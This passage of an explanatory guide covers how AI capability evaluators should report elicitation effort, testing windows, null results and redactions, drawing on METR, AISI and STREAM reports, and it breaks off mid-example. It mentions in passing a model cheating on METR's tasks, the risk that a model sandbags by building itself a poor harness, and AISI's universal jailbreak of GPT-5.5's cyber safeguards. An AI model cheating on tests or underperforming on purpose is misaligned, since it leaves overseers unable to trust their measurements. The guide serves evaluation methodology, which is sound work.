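- People: how many worked on it, for how many hours, and with what expertise. A chemist may spot a promising but incomplete answer that a software engineer would miss, while the engineer is more likely to spot a broken tool.
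- Versions: how many prompts and harness designs they tried, including those they discarded.
- Advice: what the developer told them about getting good performance from the model, and whether they followed it.
- Stopping rule: why they stopped making changes.

When the evaluator compares models, it should report the hours spent on each one. A model that got a week of elicitation work may outscore an equally capable model that got an afternoon. *Evaluation Cards*, a reporting framework from June 2026, includes a question about how evaluators identified or controlled for differences in effort, time and prompt format.

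Developers know a lot about how to run their own models, so their advice can save an evaluator days of trial and error. For METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex. METR's report lists the guide but does not describe how METR used it. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists an assumption that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. If that assumption was wrong, METR's measurements could be much too low. A statement should specify whether the developer confirmed such an assumption in writing. Because this assumption covers only drastic improvements, a developer could confirm it and still have withheld several moderate ones that together make a large difference.

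The stopping rule matters because a final score doesn't show what more work would have achieved. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the AI Security Institute, makes this point about pass rates, which by themselves don't show the gain from each extra unit of engineering effort. An evaluator can give some idea of that gain by reporting how the score changed from version to version, much as it would plot scores against token budgets.

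In the invented evaluation, the tools and prompting work could take up one paragraph:

> The model had a Linux command line with common network-attack tools and could write and run code. We withheld internet access so that it could not reach real systems. The harness summarised earlier work when the context filled up and retried failed commands twice. Three staff, two of them professional security testers, spent 80 hours in total on prompts and the harness from 2 to 6 March. They tried 14 versions on three practice networks and followed the company's set-up guide. They stopped because they needed the remaining days for the final runs. The final checkpoint completed an average of 45% of the steps on the practice networks with version 10 and 50% with version 14.

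The last two sentences are the most useful for judging the null result. The staff stopped because of the schedule, while their changes were still helping. If the last four versions had made no difference, readers could be more confident that another week of similar work would have added little, though a very different harness might still have helped.

### Why the tuning questions must stay separate

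Each new version of a prompt gives the evaluator another chance to get lucky. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 20 questions. With p for the true success rate and n for the number of questions, chance alone makes each prompt's score vary by a standard deviation of:

σ = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √[0.3 × 0.7 / 20] ≈ 10 percentage points

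If the prompts' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 50% on average, but the same prompt would average 30% on new questions. A larger test reduces this inflation: with 200 questions, the best score would be about 36%. The inflation is also usually smaller than in this example, because different prompts tend to fail on the same hard questions. But evaluators can also write hints into a prompt after seeing which questions the model got wrong, and that can inflate the score by more than luck does.

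The International Network's July 2026 guide deals with this by dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, on which staff try things by hand and see how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, on which they compare prompts, settings and other choices.
3. An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which they don't look at until they have finished tuning, and which alone supplies the reported score.

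The guide asks evaluators to record every change they make, why they made it, and how it affected the results. It also asks them to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. *Evaluation Cards* similarly asks for the purpose of each set and the reason for the division. Without these records, a reader can't tell whether the final set-up came from a systematic search or was the luckiest of many attempts.

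The guide refers evaluators to the AI Security Institute's protocol for more detail, and the protocol covers the experiment around the split. The institute's researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then check that the model uses its tools properly, fix any egregious failures and work through prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. They report which changes helped and which didn't, so colleagues don't have to repeat the unsuccessful ones. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, so two teams that follow the protocol could still end up with quite different prompts.

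The percentages are only a starting point, and the absolute number of questions matters more, according to the guide. An evaluator with 50 hacking tasks might use 3 for exploration, 37 for tuning and 10 for the final score. If the model failed all 10, with one attempt at each, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% calculation used for the 60 failures. When there are few tasks, it may therefore be better to use more of them for the final score and fewer for tuning.

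Tuning on the reported questions also does less harm to a null result than to a high score. Such tuning biases scores upward, so if the model still fails, the failure is stronger evidence that it can't do the tasks. A success on a tuning task still shows that the model can do that task, provided that the prompt didn't give away the solution, and an attacker would also adapt the set-up to the target. The evaluator can report such a success separately and leave it out of the average. In the invented evaluation, the staff tuned only on the practice networks, so the 60 attempts measure how the model does on a network for which nobody had adapted the harness.

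### Sort the failures

In a failure review, staff read failed runs and separate what the model couldn't do from what the test prevented it from doing. METR's work in 2024 showed that many failures can fall into the second group. METR improved its harness for OpenAI's o1-preview over a few days, and the model's performance rose substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, which is one reason METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had a similar experience with o1 later that year.

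A METR researcher cautioned that METR's broad definition of "spurious" failures included problems that small changes to the harness would not solve. From experiments with earlier models, the researcher guessed that about half of the spurious failures could be fixed with little effort. One commentator had assumed that 70% of all failures were spurious. If both figures were right, about 35% of failures would be easy to fix. Fixing them could raise a model's score from 40% to 61%, if every repaired run then succeeded. Both figures are rough, but they show why a score can be far too low if nobody reviews the failures.

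The type of failure determines what the evaluator should do next:

| What the run shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool crashed or a file was missing | Broken task or harness | Repair it and rerun; if that is impossible, exclude the run |
| The model forgot or repeated earlier work | Poor memory handling | Try compaction or retained reasoning |
| The model misread the task or used the wrong format | Unclear prompt | Reword it, using the tuning set |
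| The scorer rejected a correct answer | Faulty scoring | Regrade by hand |
| The model declined or gave a deliberately vague answer | Refusal | Use a helpful-only version, or report the number |
| The model had working tools and ample tokens but chose poorly | Possibly a real limit | Count the failure and list the remedies tried |

Scoring faults can be hard to notice until a model is good enough to expose them. When the HAL team reviewed Opus 4.5's failures on CORE-Bench, it found eight tasks where the model's answers deserved credit and one that was impossible to complete because a dataset was no longer online. Correcting these raised the score from 78% to 95%. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough to run into the errors.

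Some harness faults look like a lack of ability. Before OpenAI changed the settings on ARC-AGI-3, the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI staff read some of the failed attempts, they saw that the model reasoned for a long time about each move and made little progress, which could easily be mistaken for a lack of skill at puzzles. They found the harness faults only when they looked more closely. Reviewers should therefore check what information the model had at each step, as well as what it wrote.

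The service that runs the model can cause failures too. The International Network warns that a provider may shorten the context window or compress the model to save computing power, which can make the model less capable. The Network suggests running the exploratory questions first and investigating any large difference from the developer's published scores.

In the invented evaluation, the staff reviewed the 60 failed attempts on 16 and 17 March. In 34, the model ran out of tokens while still making progress. In 6, a scanning tool crashed and blocked the attack. In the other 20, the model got stuck despite having working tools and tokens to spare. The evaluator could no longer rerun the 6 faulty attempts, so it should exclude them, which raises the upper bound on the success rate only slightly, from 4.9% to 5.4%. More importantly, only 20 of the 60 failures look like limits of the model,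 and a better harness might overcome some of those.

### When AI agents do the elicitation

Person-hours are becoming a less reliable measure of effort because AI agents can now do much of this work. The International Network's guide treats automated prompt optimisation, in which one model rewrites another's prompts, as an ordinary alternative to rewriting them by hand. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, its experts found a way round them and used Codex to build a harness that applied the method throughout long conversations. OpenAI describes the result as a universal jailbreak, which worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

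The model under test can also improve its own set-up. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox, an isolated computer on which it could run code, and the model wrote a set of tools for each game. In one maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The evaluator's staff wrote none of these tools. Eighty hours of staff time could therefore produce 14 handwritten prompts or several thousand that agents wrote and tested overnight.

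When agents do part of the work, a statement should name the model used and report how many versions it tried, how many tokens it used, and how many hours people spent supervising it. The statement should also identify the score the agent was optimizing and the questions it had access to. Automation makes overfitting easier. In the example with 20 questions, trying 200 prompts instead of 20 would raise the best score from about 50% to nearly 60%, with no change in the model's ability. An agent may also find a prompt that exploits a flaw in the scoring, so someone should read the runs that produced any sudden improvement.

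If the tested model builds its own harness, it could deliberately underperform by building a poor one, and its failures would then look like a real lack of ability. A reasonable check is to compare the result with the model's result in a harness built by people or by a different model.

Attackers can use the same agents. Describing a misuse actor as ten professionals working for several months is much less informative about the actor's capacity if each of them can direct dozens of agents. An evaluator that uses person-weeks to show it matched such an actor's effort should therefore also compare the automated work on both sides.

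## Word the conclusion when testing was cut short

An evaluator that has recorded its time, compute, access, tools and prompting work still has to decide what to conclude. This is hardest when testing ended too early, because the developer and the public want a clear answer but the evidence supports only part of one. The table lists four possible conclusions, starting with the one that should reassure readers most. The sample wordings refer to the network attack in the invented evaluation.

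| Conclusion | Sample wording | Record of effort that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged absent under stated effort | "We judge that a group with these resources could not use this model to take over a network like this one." | Effort comparable to that group's, on the final checkpoint; no refusals; fine-tuning, or a reason why it would not help; scores that stopped rising with more tokens and better prompts; failures that look like real limits |
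| Did not appear, and more effort might find it | "The model never took over the network. With more tokens or fine-tuning, it might." | A test that mostly worked, with few refusals or broken tools; all five items of effort; a note of which ones ran short |
| Lower bound | "The model completes at least 10 of the 20 steps on average." | Genuine successes that someone has checked; a reason to expect more, such as scores that were still rising |
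| No conclusion | "Our tests are not evidence either way." | What the evaluator tried, and why the results are uninformative |

A lower bound ranks third only because it offers little reassurance. It may be the best supported of the four as a claim about what the model can do.

One evaluation can support several of these conclusions. The invented evaluation doesn't justify concluding that the capability is absent, because more than half of the attempts ran out of tokens and the company refused fine-tuning. But 20 of the failures looked like real limits, so offering no conclusion would ignore evidence. The evaluator should report that the takeover did not appear but might with more effort, and give the 10 steps separately as a lower bound.

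### How short the published windows were

Evaluators often have about a week with a model before its release. Most of the dates below come from miclchen's compilation. METR gave the start of its access to GPT-4.5, and METR (2026) gave the length of its access to Claude Opus 5.5. The third column shows the maximum number of working days consistent with each account, ignoring public holidays and excluding the release day.

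| Evaluator and model | Account of the time | Working days at most | What the account leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o1-preview | 3 to 9 September 2024 | 5 | How many staff worked on it |
| METR, GPT-4.5 | Access to an earlier checkpoint began a week before release | 5 | How many of those days METR spent testing |
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "Most of the work" took place in a single week | 5 for most of it | How long the rest took |
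| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Access began on 22 September 2025, a week before launch | 5 | How many of those days AISI spent testing |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026, with two checkpoints | 6 | How SecureBio split the time between checkpoints |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "Two weeks", with a first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and preliminary findings on 14 November | 9 before the preliminary findings | How much testing came later |
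| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Access over 10 business days | 10 | How many staff worked on it |

The longest of these windows is half the 20 business days that the EU code gives as an example. When a report gives dates but no duration, readers can still work out the most time an evaluator could have had. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 on biology and biosecurity, had about three business days with each checkpoint if it split its time evenly.

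For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave neither the dates nor the duration of its access, so readers cannot work out even the maximum time it had to test the model. METR did list what it had access to, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, so readers can judge how deep the access was.

### What a judgement of absence rests on

METR judged it unlikely that GPT-4.5 posed large risks, although it had at most five working days with an earlier checkpoint. METR (2025) said it based this judgment mainly on its general understanding of what current models could and couldn't do. It did not think its own tests or the results OpenAI had shared were enough to rule out all large-scale risks, partly because tests before release don't address the risks of a company using a model internally.

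METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR did not consider its own time-horizon estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR aimed to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months. Two weeks of testing could hardly support a claim about models that did not exist yet, so METR drew on the effects of earlier systems and the fairly predictable trend in its time-horizon estimates.

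An evaluator that ignored background knowledge would give worse advice, but readers need to know how much of its confidence came from testing. Suppose the trend suggests a 5% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and a short search with a detection rate of 40% finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance is now about 3%. The evaluator can fairly call the capability unlikely, but its tests lowered the probability by only two percentage points. A reader who already knows the trend and treats the evaluator's judgement as independent evidence would count the trend twice.

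The trend is also least reliable when a model improves abruptly, and evaluators test new models partly to catch such jumps. An evaluator whose judgement rests mostly on the trend should therefore say so in the sentence that states the judgement, as in "We think this capability is unlikely, mainly because earlier models were far from having it; our five days of testing add little evidence."

The staff in the invented evaluation would have to do much more work before they could conclude from tests alone that the model lacks the capability. They would have to raise the token budget until the average number of completed steps stopped rising, fine-tune the model on good demonstrations and repair the scanning tool. They would then have to compare their total effort with that of the attackers they had in mind. The model's failure on a very easy test could justify the same conclusion with far less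 work.

### Say which resource ran short

METR's finding on o1-preview shows how an evaluator can report a null result after a short test. METR found that o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The comparison is useful, but readers have no basis for treating it as a limit on what the models can do. METR's changes to the harness had already helped so much that a reader can infer another week of engineering might well have changed the result.

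In its evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR gave two DeepSeek-R1 versions 8 million tokens per run and the other models 2 million. Based on a preliminary analysis, it did not expect a larger budget to substantially help any model except Qwen2.5-72B. It spent about one workday on elicitation per model and acknowledged that a different harness might draw out their capabilities much more effectively. Readers can therefore tell that the token budget probably didn't hold most of the models back, but that too little time spent on the harness might have.

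The caveat in a joint report on OpenAI's o1 was much less specific. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' institutes, called their findings preliminary and described them as a partial assessment at one point in time, based on rapidly evolving methods. This was true, as it would have been of almost any evaluation that year. A caveat this general can't help a reader estimate the detection rate, because it would read the same after two days of testing as after two months. If evaluators attach it to every result, readers will also learn to skip it, even when the shortage of time mattered.

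An evaluator should also say whether the lack of time probably made the model look weaker or stronger than it is. A model usually looks weaker when evaluators have too little time to repair tools, but it can look stronger if nobody has had time to check its successes for cheating. A very short test may have both errors, and readers can't tell from "results are preliminary" which is larger.

### What "at least" means in a lower bound

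METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in a "limited window" in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate and the interval probably deal with different kinds of error, which would explain why the interval extends well below 16 hours even though the estimate is "16 hours or more".

The confidence interval covers chance variation, such as which tasks METR included and how the model performed on them. "At least" allows for errors that would make the estimate too low. METR's suite had too few tasks longer than 16 hours, and a limited testing window makes under-elicitation more likely. A cautious reader who wants a floor should therefore use the interval's lower bound, 8.5 hours. The upper bound of 55 hours is not a dependable ceiling, because the interval doesn't account for under-elicitation.

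"Limited window" could mean three days or three weeks, so it doesn't show how serious that last problem was. Readers also can't easily look it up, because METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports on individual models, and none is for Mythos Preview. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

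METR's estimate of 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like its figures for o3 and o4-mini, is best read as a lower bound. METR did most of the work in one week but published the report on 4 April 2025, more than a month after the model's release in February. Readers who looked only at the dates might have assumed METR had far more time. The interval between a release and a report can include writing, review and waiting for approval, so an evaluator should not let readers mistake it for testing time.

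An evaluator that writes "at least" should say why the true value might be higher, because the remedy depends on the reason. The evaluator needs a better test if the tasks were too short, but if the staff had no time to improve the harness, the developer can provide a longer testing window next time.

### When to offer no conclusion

Sometimes the results are too unreliable to support even a lower bound. METR's time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly that unreliable because the model cheated.

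| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three estimates and declined to call any of them a robust measurement. This was better than publishing only the 11.3 hours, even though that figure came from METR's standard method. A reader who saw it alone would not know that another, arguably reasonable choice gives a figure six times as high. It was also better than publishing nothing, since the high rate of cheating is itself a finding about the model.

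An evaluator may also offer no conclusion because it never examined the question. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR wrote that it had not tried to assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). Without this statement, readers might mistake the absence of a warning for a clean result. The statement also means METR doesn't have to make a weak claim about something that ten days of capability tests were not designed to measure.

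Sometimes an evaluator plans to examine a question and then cannot. METR spent part of 2026 at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, such as a lack of time, but readers would not have known to ask about it if METR had described only the work it finished.

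If a statement gives no conclusion, the evaluator should explain in it whether they never planned to answer the question, tried and got unusable results, or lost the chance to try. They should also ask readers not to count the testing as evidence of safety. Without that request, a developer can truthfully report that an outside organisation tested the model and raised no concerns.

Evaluators who are allowed to offer no conclusion could use that option to avoid unwelcome findings. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has some reason to stay silent when its results look bad but uncertain. The best protection is to publish the observations anyway, as METR did with the three estimates. An evaluator that saw a worrying behaviour twice in a test it considers unreliable can describe both occasions without saying how common the behaviour is.

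### Keep the caveat beside the result

METR put the o1-preview result and its main caveat in the same sentence. Anyone quoting the finding would have to leave out half the sentence to make it sound stronger, and other readers can easily notice that. A caveat several pages away is much easier to omit, even by accident.

In its summary in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, METR called its evaluation of the model preliminary and reported that it had used five tasks and had access for 10 business days. It also wrote that the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

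The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model mentions none of these limits beside the result. It says that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It then adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." A reader who stops there could easily believe that an outsider had thoroughly tested and confirmed the determination.

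Anthropic used almost the same sentence three weeks earlier, in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. Alongside this, Anthropic didn't state how long METR tested the models, what level of access it had or how many tasks it used. METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for these models either, so readers have less to check the summary against than they do for Opus 5.5.

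The main problem is the phrase "consistent with", which would be accurate at any detection rate. A weak search will usually find nothing even if the model has the capability, and that result is still consistent with the capability being absent. With a detection rate of d and no false alarms, a null result is (1 − d) times as likely if the capability is present as if it is absent. At a detection rate of 10%, that ratio is 0.9, so the result barely helps a reader tell the two apart.

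An executive summary can't repeat every limitation, but it has room for the most important ones. Anthropic could have written:

METR's preliminary testing (five tasks, 10 business days of access) was consistent with this determination but was not designed to verify compliance with our thresholds.

This is about three times as long as the original sentence, and it gives a reader a fair idea of how much weight the testing deserves.

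METR used a similar approach in a review it published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with a note on scope and access. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Readers therefore learn how limited the evidence was before they reach the conclusions.

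### The evaluator's words and the developer's

The two accounts of GPT-4.5 differ mainly in how much uncertainty they express. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes the company's safety evaluations as extensive and reports that it "did not find any significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models". METR also thought large risks unlikely, but explained why the tests could not rule them out. OpenAI was summarising its own work rather than METR's, and its sentence words a null result properly. But readers are likely to remember it as "there was no increase in risk", especially with the word "extensive" just before it.

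A developer has good reason to summarise evaluators' reports, because it has to combine dozens of tests, some by outsiders, into an overall judgement, and few people will read every report. But it also has a stake in the result, so it should quote the evaluator's conclusion in full, including the caveat, and put its own interpretation in a separate sentence.

The developer may still have influenced a text published under an evaluator's name. METR drafted the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers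 not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or remove any part of it. The reviewers reported that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the company's review. This is much more useful than a general statement that the developer "had an opportunity to comment", because readers want to know what the developer could have changed and what it did change. A report can state both in two sentences near the conclusion.

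### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 had few of the time problems described so far. Bot Mutiny reports that about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. That is roughly 140 person-days, more than nine times as many as the evaluator in the invented example worked on the final checkpoint.

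The type of access is harder to establish than the time. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". That was two weeks before the assessment ended, so the description may not fit all eleven weeks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. When access changes during an assessment, the evaluator should date each change, as it would each new checkpoint.

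Even with this much time, METR was uncertain about its main estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic had said its own measures did not show. If the overall figure were 3, AI alone would have made progress about 2.6 times as fast. Anthropic and METR may have measured somewhat different things, but a reader told only that outside findings were "consistent" with Anthropic's determination would not have known that the margin might be so narrow.

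More time might not have narrowed the range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An evaluator in this position should say the evidence was ambiguous rather than blame the schedule, or readers might expect a longer study to settle the question.

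Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR shared its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of short evaluations often don't know how hard the evaluator looked, but here they know a good deal about the effort and cannot check the reasoning. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives evaluators a reason to soften such criticism.

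The deeper access helped METR disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data for this review. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed a different section, had only the report itself. The sentence "METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report" would be accurate, but it would give the lightweight review the same standing as one backed by eleven weeks of work inside the company.

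## Draft the effort paragraph without revealing hazardous detail

An evaluator has to describe the work behind its conclusion, but some details of that work could help an attacker. To judge how hard the evaluator looked, readers need to know how many prompts the staff tried, how long they spent and whether the last few versions were still improving the results. The evaluator can report these facts without telling an attacker what to type, and readers don't need to see a working prompt.

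### What to publish and what to withhold

| Part of the effort | Usually safe to publish | May need withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Dates, person-days, staff expertise | Names of staff |
| Compute | Token budget, attempts, cost, whether scores were still rising | The cost of a successful attack |
| Model access | What the developer granted and refused | Details of the developer's internal systems |
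| Tools | Standard tools, by name or type | Specialist set-ups that make an attack work |
| Prompting | Hours, number of versions, scores for each | Working prompts and ways round safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Method, number of examples, cost | The training data |
| Tasks | Number, format, how the evaluator checked them | Questions, answers, network designs |

There is no settled rule for what to share and what to withhold. By February 2026, members of the International Network had agreed that a report should describe the elicitation for each evaluation separately, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to disclose among the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces a piece by the Canadian AI Safety Institute as one response.

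In the Canadian piece, published in July 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to share as much as they can, including at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation and any conflicts of interest. It advises deliberate exceptions for datasets with dangerous content, findings from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test questions that could leak into training data.

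Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), evaluators share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create a hazard. They share elicitation details only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and keep training data private even from most of those.

The two documents differ little on effort. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that evaluators may publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as the use of tools. The Canadian list of minimum contents has no item for effort, but hours and token budgets fall under none of its three exceptions. The Forum's decision to keep elicitation methods in the restricted tier is more contentious. Many experts wanted the methods made public, but the Forum restricted them because it found too little consensus. Its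 members are AI developers, who have commercial as well as safety reasons for secrecy.

The result also affects what an evaluator can safely publish. Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a capability. This makes sense because a null result gives attackers less to exploit and readers more to check. After a success, details about effort can be hazardous. Attackers could learn from "We got past the safeguards in six hours for $50" that an attack takes little time or money, so an evaluator may need to withhold those figures until the developer has fixed the weakness. The Forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

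If evaluators published effort figures only after null results, though, readers would soon treat missing figures as a sign of danger. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding, before testing, to publish the dates, person-days and access regardless of the results, and to withhold only the figures that show how little effort an attack takes.

### Ranges, categories and a confidential annex

If an exact figure is sensitive, such as a cost that would reveal a negotiated price, a range may do. The range has to be narrow enough that both ends support the same conclusion. Suppose every attempt failed and the evaluator reports "between 10 and 100 attempts". By the same 95% calculation used for the 60 failures, the model's success rate could be as high as 26% if there were 10 attempts, but no higher than 3% if there were 100, so readers learn little. "Between 50 and 70 attempts" gives upper limits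 of 5.8% and 4.2%, which is nearly as useful as the exact number. A minimum, such as "at least 50 attempts", is often enough, since a cautious reader would use the lower end of a range anyway.

A report can describe elicitation effort by naming the categories of technique used instead of explaining the methods. Sample text by McCaslin and colleagues describes an invented team that used 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways round content filters and 3 ways of retrieving knowledge that the developer had tried to remove, all developed in 240 person-hours over six weeks. This tells readers that the team attacked each kind of safeguard without giving an attacker anything usable, although the 47 techniques could still be variations on one idea. The Canadian piece adds a useful test, which is whether someone could work out the technique from the description. It also suggests that evaluators could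 publish invented examples in place of dangerous questions.

Everything else can go in a confidential annex. The Canadian piece distinguishes the public from two other audiences, trusted bodies such as governments and the developer itself, and they need different things:

- The developer needs the working prompts and any weaknesses the staff found, so that it can fix them. It should not get the whole test set, because it could train later models on similar questions. (It may already have some of the questions if the model ran on its servers.)
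- A government body needs the task content and the evidence of danger, and may have staff with the clearance to judge them.
- A second evaluator needs the harness, the settings and the run logs, so that it can repeat part of the work.

For the outside review of its gpt-oss fine-tuning, OpenAI similarly gave assessors records of the model's test runs and details of the training method.

An evaluator that withholds information should say what kind of information it is and whether it matters. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that evaluators state whether redactions are material to their conclusions. METR went further in its review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and described the one material edit OpenAI had requested. The edit removed a mention of differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers can therefore see that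 the edit removed part of the paper's history and not a finding about the model.

Developers can also use confidentiality to hide an awkward result. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that a broad right to withhold findings can leave the public with little more than a statement that a review took place. They describe an arrangement under which OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. An evaluator can use that kind of exception by including the access window, the token budget and the list of access granted and refused in the agreed description, so that the developer can't remove them later if it dislikes the result.

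### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 items for chemical and biological tests, three of them about elicitation. A report gets half a point for an item if it includes the minimum detail, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details.

| Item | Minimum | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which tested versions matched the released one, and which had reduced safeguards | If nobody tested the released version, an estimate of how its capabilities differ |
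| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't; how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling, tools, harness and any fine-tuning | How testers designed the prompts, with examples if possible; limits on tokens or time; the fine-tuning data or method |

"Sampling" here means how the testers chose among the model's answers, such as keeping the best of five.

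A developer loses no points for leaving out sensitive details as long as it confirms in the report that an independent party received those specific details, and includes that party's attestation. Writing "withheld for security reasons" is not enough. McCaslin and colleagues apply this rule to methods for getting round safeguards, and to cases where only sensitive details could show that the testers looked hard enough. An attestation is worth little if the independent party barely read the material, so that party should state what it read.

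STREAM's three elicitation items mention time only for attempts to get round safeguards. A report could earn full marks on all three without saying how many days the testers had the model, how many hours they spent on prompts, or what access the developer refused. (A separate item covers how long the developer's staff had to consider the results before release.) STREAM also scores the reporting rather than the testing, so a thorough description of weak testing can score well. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, but a developer shouldn't present a high score as evidence that its tests were good.

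Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, but none fully described its elicitation methods. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers withhold some details to avoid helping attackers, and other details because they are commercially valuable. In both cases, they recommend that a third party check the full details and report publicly whether the elicitation followed best practice.

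Some of the most useful details are harmless. In one test of practical virology knowledge, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers later used a harder format, in which the model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but not that an easier format might hide a difference between the models. It could have added that warning in one sentence without revealing any test questions.

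### Two versions of the same evaluation

The company in the invented evaluation could summarise the work like this:

> Before release, an independent evaluator extensively tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using industry-standard methods. The evaluator found no evidence of dangerous capabilities and judged the model safe.

Real summaries are often no better. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details about their methods. They cite analyses that found reporting had worsened over time, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that it had become more detailed.

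The evaluator could instead write:

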